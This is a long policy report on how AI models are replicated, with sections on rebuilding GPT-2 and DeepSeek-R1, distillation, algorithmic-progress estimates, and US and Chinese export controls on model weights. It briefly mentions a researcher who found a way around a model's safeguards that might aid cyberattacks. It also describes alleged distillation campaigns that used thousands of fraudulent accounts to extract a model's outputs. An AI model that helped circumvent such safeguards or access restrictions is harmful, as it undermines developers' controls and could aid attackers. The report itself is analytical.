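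An open-weight agent fell behind again on a harder test. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to choose training data that would improve a model in mathematics, code, finance, medicine and science at once, and scored the results on questions the agents never saw. Averaged over three base models, the agent running Claude Opus 5 gained 2.3 points and the one running GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.6. The agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, lost 0.3. On one base model, it raised the medicine score by 4.7 points but lowered the mathematics score by 8.7. Wang and colleagues ran this agent only once per base model, and the name "Flash" suggests that DeepSeek built the model for speed and low cost, so the result does not establish how well the best open-weight models would do.

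On the related task of improving the steps of a machine-learning project, *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) found that agents running GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 did slightly worse than those running Claude or GPT models, but clearly better than the baseline. Together, these results suggest that models with published weights can already do some of the work of training small models. They are much weaker evidence about training large ones. Rank and colleagues used base models of up to about 4 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues used none larger than 7 billion. None of the agents pretrained a model, the stage that uses most of the computing power.

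### Which classification fits

Weights are a product if judged by how they are used. Someone with a suitable server can start using them the day they get them, which is not true of drawings or a machine tool. The US export list nevertheless puts them in its technology group.

Anyone can duplicate model weights without a factory, so in this respect they are most like a compiled program and unlike a rifle or a machine tool. Limiting how many copies an exporter may ship would achieve nothing after the first, though a rule on chips could still limit how many copies people run.

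The description "means of production" fits weights best when they are used to build improved models, and Composer is the clearest example. Someone who holds the weights can turn one model into several others that are better than the original at particular jobs, but all of them start from the same base and architecture. Weights are a poor design because an engineer cannot read them, as one reads drawings, to see what to change. The training recipe is closer to such drawings.

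Under the test of independence, weights are partly a means of production and partly a product. They resemble a means of production because a holder no longer needs the developer to run or adapt the model, just as a country with its own rifle factory no longer needs a rifle supplier. They resemble a product because a holder who wants a fundamentally better model must wait for the developer's next release or learn to pretrain one.

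The usual classes do not account for an agent's weights becoming production equipment as the model becomes more capable. A rifle stays in the same class when it is made more accurate, but two weights files of the same size and format can belong in different classes if one model can only transcribe speech and the other can train new models. An export official would have to test what each model can do to tell them apart.

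Even then, the answer might change. When Wang and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only the harness, the average gain ranged from 0.2 to 4.3 points. A developer could publish its weights after finding in tests that they make poor production equipment, and a few months later someone else could write a harness that makes them better at it.

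## What it takes to rebuild a capable model without its weights

A developer that cannot get a model's weights can try to train another model that performs about as well. The new model's weights won't match the original's, because two runs of the same recipe usually produce different weights, so people judge a replication by comparing its test scores with the original's. Replication takes computing power, data, a training recipe, engineering and know-how.

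| Ingredient | What a release can supply | What the builder still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | None, though a good recipe reduces how much the builder needs | Chips for the full training run |
| Data | All of it, if the developer may lawfully share it | Substitutes for anything withheld or since deleted |
| Training recipe | Nearly all of it | Changes to suit a different size of model or type of chip |
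| Engineering | Training code and tools | Staff to run the code on the builder's machines and repair failures |
| Know-how | Some, through logs and accounts of failed experiments | Judgement about what to try next and when to stop a run |

A recipe saves computing power because the final training run uses only part of a developer's computing budget. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final runs. If a developer spent two-thirds of its computing budget on experiments, someone who received the recipe and skipped them all would need only a third of that budget. Most recipients would still run some experiments to check that the recipe works on their own machines, but they would avoid most of the dead ends.

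### Seven years of rebuilding GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. It published a paper and a small version but withheld the full model because it was worried about misuse. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that this strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate. They trained their own version at Brown University and published its weights that August, before OpenAI released its own.

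The Brown team had neither OpenAI's training data nor its training code. They collected a similar set of web pages by following the description in OpenAI's paper, and adapted code that other researchers had published. On most of the datasets they tried, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's. The computing power would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*.

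Another attempt that year went worse. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich described training a model of the same size with free computing power from a Google research programme. He planned to publish it unless someone convinced him not to, but he kept it private. His later tests showed that it performed more like OpenAI's smallest version of GPT-2 than its largest. Both teams had OpenAI's paper and enough chips, so the difference probably came from their data or from engineering details that the paper did not specify.

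Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has since made GPT-2 very cheap to rebuild. In 2024 he retrained it in 24 hours for $672 on one machine with eight H100 chips (Tom's Hardware, *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*). His next project, nanochat, is about 8,000 lines of public code that train a small chatbot from start to finish. Willison reported in *nanochat* that twelve hours of training would produce a model slightly better than GPT-2. By January 2026 Karpathy needed only three hours, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026).

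| Run | Training time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original, 2019 | 168 hours on 32 Google chips | $43,000 |
| Karpathy, 2024 | 24 hours on eight H100s | $672 |
| First version of nanochat, 2025 | 12 hours on eight H100s | $290 |
| nanochat, January 2026 | 3.04 hours on eight H100s | $73 |

Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* reports a later record of 1.65 hours at a cost of $48, or about $40 at the hourly price Karpathy paid. One improvement in between came in March 2026, when a contributor cut nanochat's training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02 by changing only the dataset.

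Karpathy calculates that the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Part of the drop comes from faster and cheaper chips. Anyone repeating his run also starts with public data and tested code, which the Brown team had to assemble. For a model as small as GPT-2, someone with a complete recipe now needs almost nothing else.

### Attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training

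The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, with a paper on how it had trained the model. DeepSeek used the kind of reinforcement learning that Cursor later used for Composer. It did not publish its training code or data.

Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect for less than $30. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on a number puzzle, and it learned to check and revise its guesses. Their project, TinyZero, confirmed that the method worked, but the resulting model was good at little besides the puzzle.

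Matching DeepSeek's scores was much harder. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University started with an Alibaba base model of 32 billion weights. DeepSeek had reported that its method brought the same model to a score of 47 on AIME, a mathematics competition. The team's first attempt to follow the published method scored 30. The team's paper, *DAPO* (2025), describes the changes that raised this to 50 in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

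One of those changes was to drop any problem on which the model's attempts all succeeded or all failed, and to draw new problems until each batch was full. When every attempt gets the same result, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. This change raised the score from 42 to 50. An experienced engineer might think of it quickly, but anyone working from DeepSeek's paper had to discover the need for it. The team then published its code and data, so later groups didn't have to rediscover it.

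Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project called Open-R1 to try to recreate what DeepSeek had not released. It had no access to the roughly 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had used to teach R1's reasoning to smaller models, so it used R1 to generate new ones. A model with 7 billion weights, trained on the new examples, roughly matched DeepSeek's model of that size.

All three projects started from base weights that someone else had published, so they rebuilt only the last stage of a model's training. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model's training run. A developer who starts from a published base therefore avoids most of the computing cost of reproducing a reasoning method, but still has to work out the recipe.

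### What the fully open projects add

Fully open projects supply the data and code that DeepSeek withheld. Epoch AI notes that Ai2's Olmo 3 did better than the leading open models of its size on several tests while training on about a sixth as many tokens. At that size, a developer can therefore publish its whole training recipe and still compete with companies that keep theirs secret. Ai2 still relied partly on other developers, because its training data included outputs from their models.

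These projects also record work that isn't visible in the finished model. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the training of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. The final run took about 276,000 GPU-hours, and experiments, debugging and a restart took another 161,000. Someone who repeated the final run with the published settings could avoid most of those additional hours.

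Stanford University's Marin project publishes its experiments as they happen, including the ones that go wrong. While the team was training a model with 32 billion weights, the error kept spiking, and ordinary fixes did not stop it. The team changed part of the architecture mid-run, kept most of the trained weights, and finished with a base model that beat Ai2's previous base model on most tests. Someone who saw only the final settings would not know why they include that change, or what to do if the same problem occurred in a larger model.

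None of these projects has tested a complete recipe on a model as large as the leading commercial ones. Their success with smaller models is good evidence that the data and methods work, but weaker evidence that an outside team could repeat a run costing a hundred times as much.

### Distillation needs only a model's outputs

A developer can also learn from a finished model without knowing how anyone built it. In distillation, the finished model is the teacher and the new one is the student. It works like this:

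1. The developer writes prompts that cover the abilities it wants, such as fixing bugs or solving equations.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the written reasoning where it can get it.
3. It removes bad answers, for instance by running the code or checking the solution to an equation.
4. It trains the student to predict each saved answer, one token at a time.
5. It tests the student and writes more prompts for whatever the student still does badly.

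In the fourth step, the training program reduces this quantity:

loss = −average of log p(next token in the teacher's answer)

Here p is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher chose. If the student gives that token a probability of 0.1, its loss is about 2.3. After training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7.

Distillation in the strict sense means training a model to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the output token alone. A customer of a hosted model usually sees only the text. Someone with the teacher's weights can calculate all the probabilities, so an open-weight release gives other developers a better teacher as well as a model to run.

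DeepSeek's results suggest how well it works to train a model on R1's answers. Alibaba's 32-billion-weight base scored 47 on AIME after reinforcement learning and 72.6 after training on R1's answers instead. R1 itself scored 79.8. For a developer who had access to R1 and wanted a high AIME score, copying its answers was both simpler and more effective than following the reinforcement learning recipe.

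Smaller student models retain less of the teacher's ability. Epoch AI lists the scores of R1's other students, which fell to 55.5 with 7 billion weights and 28.9 with 1.5 billion. A student may also do well on the tests its developer had in mind but badly on other tasks, particularly those that require knowing many facts.

### The 2026 allegations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with the model. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

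Some of the alleged uses go beyond collecting answers. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of having Claude grade responses against a set of criteria, which would supply scores for reinforcement learning. It also says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. MiniMax allegedly focused on coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

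Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It describes resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replace banned ones, and says one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. It says it identified the companies through IP addresses, payment methods and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The post includes no logs that an outsider could check. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and uses the allegations to argue for them, so it has an interest in people believing that its rivals copied a lot.

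Before Anthropic's accusation, DeepSeek had responded to a suspicion that it copied OpenAI's models. In material published with the R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025, it said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models, but that the web pages used to train its base model might contain text those models had written. The response doesn't cover Claude.

Fast Company Middle East reports that Google has made similar complaints about Gemini, including one about an actor who allegedly prompted it more than 100,000 times. Fortune (2026) describes a wider dispute over what counts as misuse and what is standard industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models, but it objects to competitors who break its terms of service and get around its regional restrictions.

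The number of exchanges does not measure how much ability the companies gained. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into its smaller models, so the amount MiniMax allegedly collected would be more than enough. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek would have collected just 1.5 billion tokens from Claude. That could improve a particular skill, but it is unlikely to account for most of what DeepSeek's models can do.

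Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power. It doubts the reduction is as large as tenfold, which is roughly the gap between leading companies and their poorer rivals. The evidence is thin because measured gains vary enormously between tests. A developer also needs its own reinforcement learning to get reliable reasoning across many kinds of task, and distillation stops working if the teacher model's owner keeps its best model private.

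### How quickly the cost of matching a model falls

Better methods and data reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. If that requirement falls by the same factor every year, the cost of matching an existing model is:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

C0 is the original cost, t is the number of years since then, and g is the yearly gain in efficiency. With g = 3, a run that cost $100 million would cost $33 million after one year and $11 million after two. To find how long it takes to reach a particular cost C, rearrange the formula:

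t = log(C0 / C) / log(g)

Going from $100 million to $1 million is a hundredfold reduction. How long that takes depends heavily on whose estimate of g is right.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of 6× per year for algorithmic progress. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published much higher figures the same month. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16× or about 60×, depending on how one averages the data. It also cites an older estimate of about 3×, based on pretraining between 2012 and 2023.

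| Yearly gain, g | Where the figure comes from | Time from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Older estimate for pretraining | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.6 years |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 1.7 years |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 years |

A government that expects four years before small organisations can afford to match a dangerous model has time to prepare. If it has only one year, it might still be debating the rules when that happens. Neither group is confident enough to rule out the other's estimate. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 (no gain) to 50. MIRI expects about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

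### Why the estimates of g differ

Ho and colleagues first combine the results of many tests into a single score for each model. They then assume that the score depends on training compute in this way:

score = k × log(training compute) + b

k measures how much extra computing power helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same score with exp(Δb / k) times less compute. With the reported values of k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, that is exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6 times less compute.

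Small errors in k have large effects because k is in the exponent. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed families of models that differ only in size. They had enough data for just three families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The Llama 2 family alone gives a g of about 4, while Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20, a result they distrust but had no strong reason to discard.

MIRI's method is simpler. It takes a level of ability, finds each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier one, and draws a line through those models. It then repeats this for higher levels. The slopes vary widely. The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a yearly gain of 2× for one level and about 30,000× for another. Ho and colleagues tried much the same method in an appendix, got results from 2× to 400× with a median around 10×, and considered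 it unreliable.

One reason for the extreme values is that some models were trained with far more computing power than necessary. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is 5 × 10^26 operations. Six and a half months later, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index of ability with 5.8 × 10^24. Treating those two models as a trend would put g above 3,000. More likely, xAI used far more computing power than it needed. But a commenter who blamed MIRI's high result on such models withdrew the claim after MIRI removed two of them, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, which lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16.

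The two groups also differ on whether to count distilled models. Ho and colleagues leave them out of their main estimate because they want to isolate improvements in method. MIRI includes them because it wants to know how soon other developers can catch up by any means. MIRI's choice makes more sense for predicting how widely an ability will spread. But a catch-up rate that depends on distillation applies only to developers who can get answers from a stronger model, so it would overstate how fast someone could catch up with a model that its owner had never let the public use.

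The target level of ability also matters. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that choosing an easy or a difficult target could change one well-known estimate about tenfold. Size may matter in the same way. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments in which a newer architecture's advantage over an older one grew from 6-fold to 26-fold as training compute rose 30-fold. This could help explain why the cost of reproducing GPT-2 has fallen only 2.5-fold a year, even with better chips, while studies of larger models find faster gains from methods and data alone.

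### What the formula leaves out

C(t) holds the price of computing power constant. That price usually falls, which would shorten every time in the table. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computing power needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold by 2019. Hardware efficiency improved about 11-fold over the same period, for a combined gain of almost 500-fold.

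Other omissions make the formula too optimistic for a newcomer. It covers the final training run but not salaries, data or failed experiments, which the first developer may have paid for years earlier. It assumes that better methods reach everyone, although companies keep many of them secret. It also leaves out the cost of running the model. Some recent models need less training partly because they do more computation for each answer, so a builder may save on training but pay more to run the model.

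A low value of C(t) means only that someone can cheaply match an old model. Meanwhile, the leading developers use the same improvements to build better ones. This is somewhat reassuring to a company worried about competition. It is much less reassuring to a regulator worried about a fixed danger, such as a model that can help people make a biological weapon, because that danger does not shrink when a better model exists.

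### How much know-how the documents replace

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons designers depended on judgement that written records could not fully preserve. AI developers have some skill of this kind. When Meta tried to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2022, hardware failures alone forced its engineers to restart training by hand at least 35 times in two months. Their model, OPT-175B, still performed roughly as well as GPT-3 overall.

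Faults in the software can be harder to notice. About a trillion tokens into training SmolLM3, the Hugging Face team saw that the model's scores were lower than they should have been, though nothing had crashed. The team eventually traced the problem to chips that shared one copy of the model and had all started from the same random numbers, and it started the run over. A less experienced team might have accepted the scores and finished a worse model.

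Once the team had fixed the fault, however, the correction became part of the code, and anyone who uses that code benefits without understanding the correction or even knowing about the problem. A written laboratory protocol cannot pass on skill in this way, because a person still has to carry it out. Training code therefore conveys more of its authors' skill than most technical documents do, though it does not help with a fault that nobody has met before.

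Staff moves also suggest that documents leave out useful knowledge. Mistral's founders came from Meta and Google DeepMind, and two of them had worked on Meta's first Llama model. They started the company in April 2023 without their former employers' code or weights. That September they published a model that, in Mistral's own tests, beat a Llama 2 model almost twice its size. A team without their experience would probably have taken longer, even with the same published papers.

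Meta's experience is further evidence that expertise matters as well as chips. The company had an enormous supply of chips in 2025 but struggled with Llama 4, and reportedly discussed dropping plans to release Behemoth, the largest version, openly. It then hired many researchers from its competitors. Its next major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released the month before. Meta was also spending more on computing power by then, so the new staff can't account for all of the improvement.

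Companies pay as though experience matters. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But DeepSeek is the best evidence that a team can develop know-how without hiring people who already have it. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China.

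A good team can sometimes reproduce a model from very little published information. DeepMind announced its protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 in late 2020 but did not publish the details until July 2021. By then a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold from a general description of the design. It scored 80 on a standard measure, against 90 for AlphaFold 2, and used about half the computing power by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI revealed little about how it had trained its first reasoning model, o1-preview, when it released the model in September 2024. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later, and Epoch AI has heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the approach in about two weeks.

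Much of the knowledge missing from a technical report therefore seems to be secret rather than impossible to write down. The *DAPO* team needed about two months to find and publish what DeepSeek's paper had omitted. It is less clear whether this also holds for the largest training runs, because only a few companies can gain experience with them and those companies publish little about what goes wrong.

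### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Epoch AI regularly measures how long open-weight models take to match the best closed model. Its latest overall measurement, from May 2026, put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its index, which combines many tests. Epoch AI says 8 points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its previous overall measurement, from October 2025, was three months, or 7 points.

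Open models lag further behind in some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The true lag may be longer than public tests show. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost half. Part of that difference may come from hosting companies that run the open models badly.

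An accurate estimate of how many months open models trail closed ones can still hide a large difference in ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 only 3.4 months after GPT-5.4's release. But on the index used for that comparison, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

The lag is a reasonable guide to when people will be able to download an ability that only paying customers have now. It is a much weaker guide to how many organisations could rebuild the model, because the lag would be the same whether the open developer invented its own methods, worked them out from published research, or distilled a competitor's model. The lag also depends on whether developers choose to release their weights. If Alibaba and Moonshot stopped doing so, the measured lag would grow even though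 both could still train the same models.

The few leading companies are also far richer than most others that might try to build a model. Kimi K2.5's 5.8 × 10^24 operations would have taken about 4 million chip-hours if Moonshot had used H100s at 40% of their top speed. At the $3 an hour that Karpathy paid, one training run would have cost roughly $12 million, not counting experiments. By contrast, anyone with a server that costs a few hundred thousand dollars can run the weights.

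## How the United States and China have applied export control to AI models

A government that controls exports of AI models can require a licence to send weights abroad, to share the means to reproduce them, or to give foreigners access to a model whose weights stay at home. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered weights, and a US order to Anthropic in June 2026 covered access. A Chinese draft of October 2026 covers weights and much of the training recipe, but not access.

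### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of it concerned exports of AI chips, but it also created an export control entry, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, that figure comes from an executive order Biden signed in 2023. At the chip speed and price used above for Kimi K2.5, a training run of that size would take about 70 million H100-hours and cost about $210 million.

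The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) limited the control to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" in its official summary. The control did not cover published weights, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them.

The bureau put weights in the technology group, which also affected the control of training methods. Technology entries mostly cover information for making something in another group, as entry 4E001 does for certain listed computers and software. Because weights were themselves technology, no existing entry seems to have covered the information needed to make them. The bureau could have added one, but Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists only one new control on models, the one on weights.

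A developer would therefore have needed a licence under 4E091 to give a foreign company a covered model, but not to give it the model's data mixture, settings and training code. The rule also restricted chips, the main equipment for making models.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security classified model weights as technology, but it claimed jurisdiction over some weights trained abroad by treating the data centre as a factory and the weights as its output. Under the rule's text, as copied in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the model had to meet the 4E091 threshold and come from a "complete plant", or a major component of one, that was itself on the US list of advanced chips and computers. For example, a French company that trained such a model on Nvidia chips in Norway would have had to follow US rules before sending the weights to Singapore.

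Under a note to this provision, covered foreign weights included any that someone had changed by post-training, for example by fine-tuning them or rounding them to fewer bits. Without the note, a recipient might have argued that a short fine-tuning run had produced a new model that was well below the threshold. But the note made no exception for heavy modification, so a foreign company that retrained a covered closed model as extensively as Cursor retrained Kimi K2.5 would still have needed US permission to send the result abroad, even though it had done most of the work itself.

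Companies headquartered in a listed group of close US allies could receive covered weights without a licence, as long as they were not located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. They also had to keep the weights in a facility that met some of the rule's security guidelines. This security requirement makes more sense for weights than for most goods, because a thief who copied the file once would have everything the recipient had.

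The rule also restricted renting out computing power. Buyers who received chips under the allied exception had to promise not to let customers from outside the group train covered models on them without permission. The bureau also warned cloud companies to ask such customers whether they meant to export the finished weights. If so, the company should apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

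Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the bureau announced that the Commerce Department had begun to rescind the rule, and the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply it. The formal repeal had apparently not happened by July 2026, when the Federal Register's entry for the rule still pointed to a planned rule for rescinding it, though lawyers often describe the rule as rescinded. Entry 4E091 is probably still in the regulations but not enforced. A later administration could revive the entry faster than it could write a new one.

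The bureau kept some control over model training. In guidance issued on the same day in May 2025, it said that people may need a licence to supply advanced chips for training a model on behalf of a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, if they know the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Americans who provide any "support" for such training may also need a licence. An American engineer who repaired a failing training run for such a customer could need one even if every technique she used came from a published paper. The guidance therefore covers know-how, which 4E091 did not, but only for a narrow set of uses.

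### The order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to these two models. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the order to a warning from Amazon, where a researcher had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the same technique worked on models that had been on the market for months. It then switched both models off for everyone.

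The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company, in confidence, that a particular export now needs a licence. Officials do not have to add anything to the control list or announce the decision. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited two authorities:

- **A regulation on military intelligence.** It restricts exports for military-intelligence use in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The order applied to all foreign persons, so it covered a bank in Frankfurt as well as a Russian intelligence officer. The department did not explain which military-intelligence uses it had in mind.
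- **A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.** It allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

The second authority fits better because it does not depend on a list of countries. But both authorities apply to exports, and Anthropic kept the weights of the two models and gave users only remote access.

### Whether a reply to a prompt is an export

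The department's order covered sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreigners inside the United States, which would be a deemed export. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a release has to reveal the technology. A brief look at an item is not necessarily enough, and neither is the possibility of access. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. Someone who uses Claude sees a reply but learns nothing directly about the weights, architecture or source code.

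The Harvard Law Review essay responds to a likely answer from the department, that access allows distillation. With ordinary software, a skilled programmer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, though slowly and imperfectly, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. The essay argues that a chatbot's reply likewise shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible.

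The comparison is persuasive for ordinary users but weaker for organised copying. A German student who asks Claude to check an essay acquires almost none of the model's ability, but copying on the scale that Anthropic alleges against MiniMax could transfer a good deal of it. A licence requirement for customers who extract replies in bulk would therefore be easier to defend than one for every foreign user.

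Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that an individual reply might count as technology if it contained information necessary to develop or produce a listed item, such as a working method for making a controlled composite. This avoids the argument about release, because the user receives the reply. But it would cover only some replies, and the department placed its licence requirement on the models themselves.

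Some of Anthropic's foreign employees work with the weights directly, and giving a person access to weights probably does release technology. A licence requirement limited to these employees would therefore have been easier to defend legally than one covering customers, but it would not have addressed the cyberattacks that prompted the order.

The Treasury Department's sanctions powers are better suited to services, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred the president from using the main sanctions statute to restrict "informational materials", and a chatbot's replies arguably qualify. The Harvard Law Review concludes that no single US law directly supports the order.

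### How the order ended

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that some trusted partners could use Mythos 5 without a licence. His letter covered named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Reddie, the partners included major US companies and government agencies.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July. On 6 July a Chinese trade bulletin, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), reported that the department had withdrawn its order. The Associated Press story *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, published by Boston 25 News, also says the department's restrictions on both models were later lifted.

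A company called Legion LegalTech had sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It argued that using a hosted model is not a release of technology and that the informational-materials limit protects Fable 5. The withdrawal removed the restriction Legion was challenging. US courts usually dismiss a case when that happens, unless they think the government is likely to reimpose the restriction, so the suit may never produce a ruling on hosted access.

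The department never had to defend its theory in detail, and it could send a similar letter to another company. This uncertainty gives officials some power, since a company that receives such a letter may comply before disputing it, as Anthropic did.

### What China's draft covers

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48 on 16 October 2026, a proposal to add 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which already includes processes for making magnets and battery materials. Twenty-three of the additions concern AI. The proposal would ban exports of six of these and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

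For large models, a developer would need a licence to export core technology if the model meets any one of three tests:

- Its training used at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It ranks in the global top ten for certain abilities at the time of export.

Core technology includes the weights, key checkpoints, underlying source code and architecture design, and techniques for making training more efficient and the finished model faster. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies to check each item separately, because a developer could export core technology without delivering a complete model. For example, a developer that sent a foreign partner only its training code could need the same licence as one that sent the weights.

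China's draft is much broader than 4E091. *DAPO* describes a method of discarding problems from which a model learns nothing. A technique like this could fall under training optimisation if a developer had used it on a listed model and nobody had published it. The draft would put the technique and the finished weights under the same licensing requirement.

China's draft export controls seem to treat model weights as part of production capability. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the draft separates weights from the products and services that companies build on them. The draft makes a similar distinction for gene therapy. A Chinese company could not sell a foreign buyer ownership of a reusable platform for developing many treatments, but that ban would not cover the technology needed for one particular drug.

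The draft would also restrict models of any size because of their training data. Chinese law gives special protection to "core data" and, one level down, to "important data". The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes important data as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The draft would ban the export of models trained on core data and require a licence for those trained on important data. A model could need a licence even if its developer exported only the weights and kept all the data in China.

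There are exceptions for important data that anyone can lawfully obtain, and for models whose training data contains no more than 0.1% important data. If officials measure that share in tokens, a model trained on 6 trillion tokens could include up to 6 billion tokens of important data. The developer would also have to take security measures, make sure the model does not reproduce the data, and show that the data did not substantially improve research ability in the relevant field.

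The Straits Times describes the 2-trillion test as applying only to models trained on important data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) treat size and data as separate grounds for control. The lawyers' reading is more likely to be correct because they go through the entries one by one, but the final wording could confirm either reading.

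Other AI entries in the draft would ban exports of certain tools that write malicious code and change it to avoid detection, and would require a licence for some AI systems that find software vulnerabilities. The draft also covers several technologies for AI agents, for designing AI chips, and for connecting more than 10,000 AI chips in one cluster.

### Which models the thresholds would catch

ChinaTalk reported on 20 October that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 operations. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that threshold. Four had more than 2 trillion weights: Moonshot's Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

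The two tests give such different results because most of these models use only some of their weights for each token. A common estimate of training compute is:

operations = 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

By the usual naming convention, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion weights and uses 95 billion of them at a time. To reach 10^26 operations, Alibaba would have had to train it on about 175 trillion tokens, almost thirty times as many as Ai2 used for Olmo 3. The model still easily meets the size test. For now, a rule based only on training compute would miss the leading Chinese models, but the size test already covers some of them.

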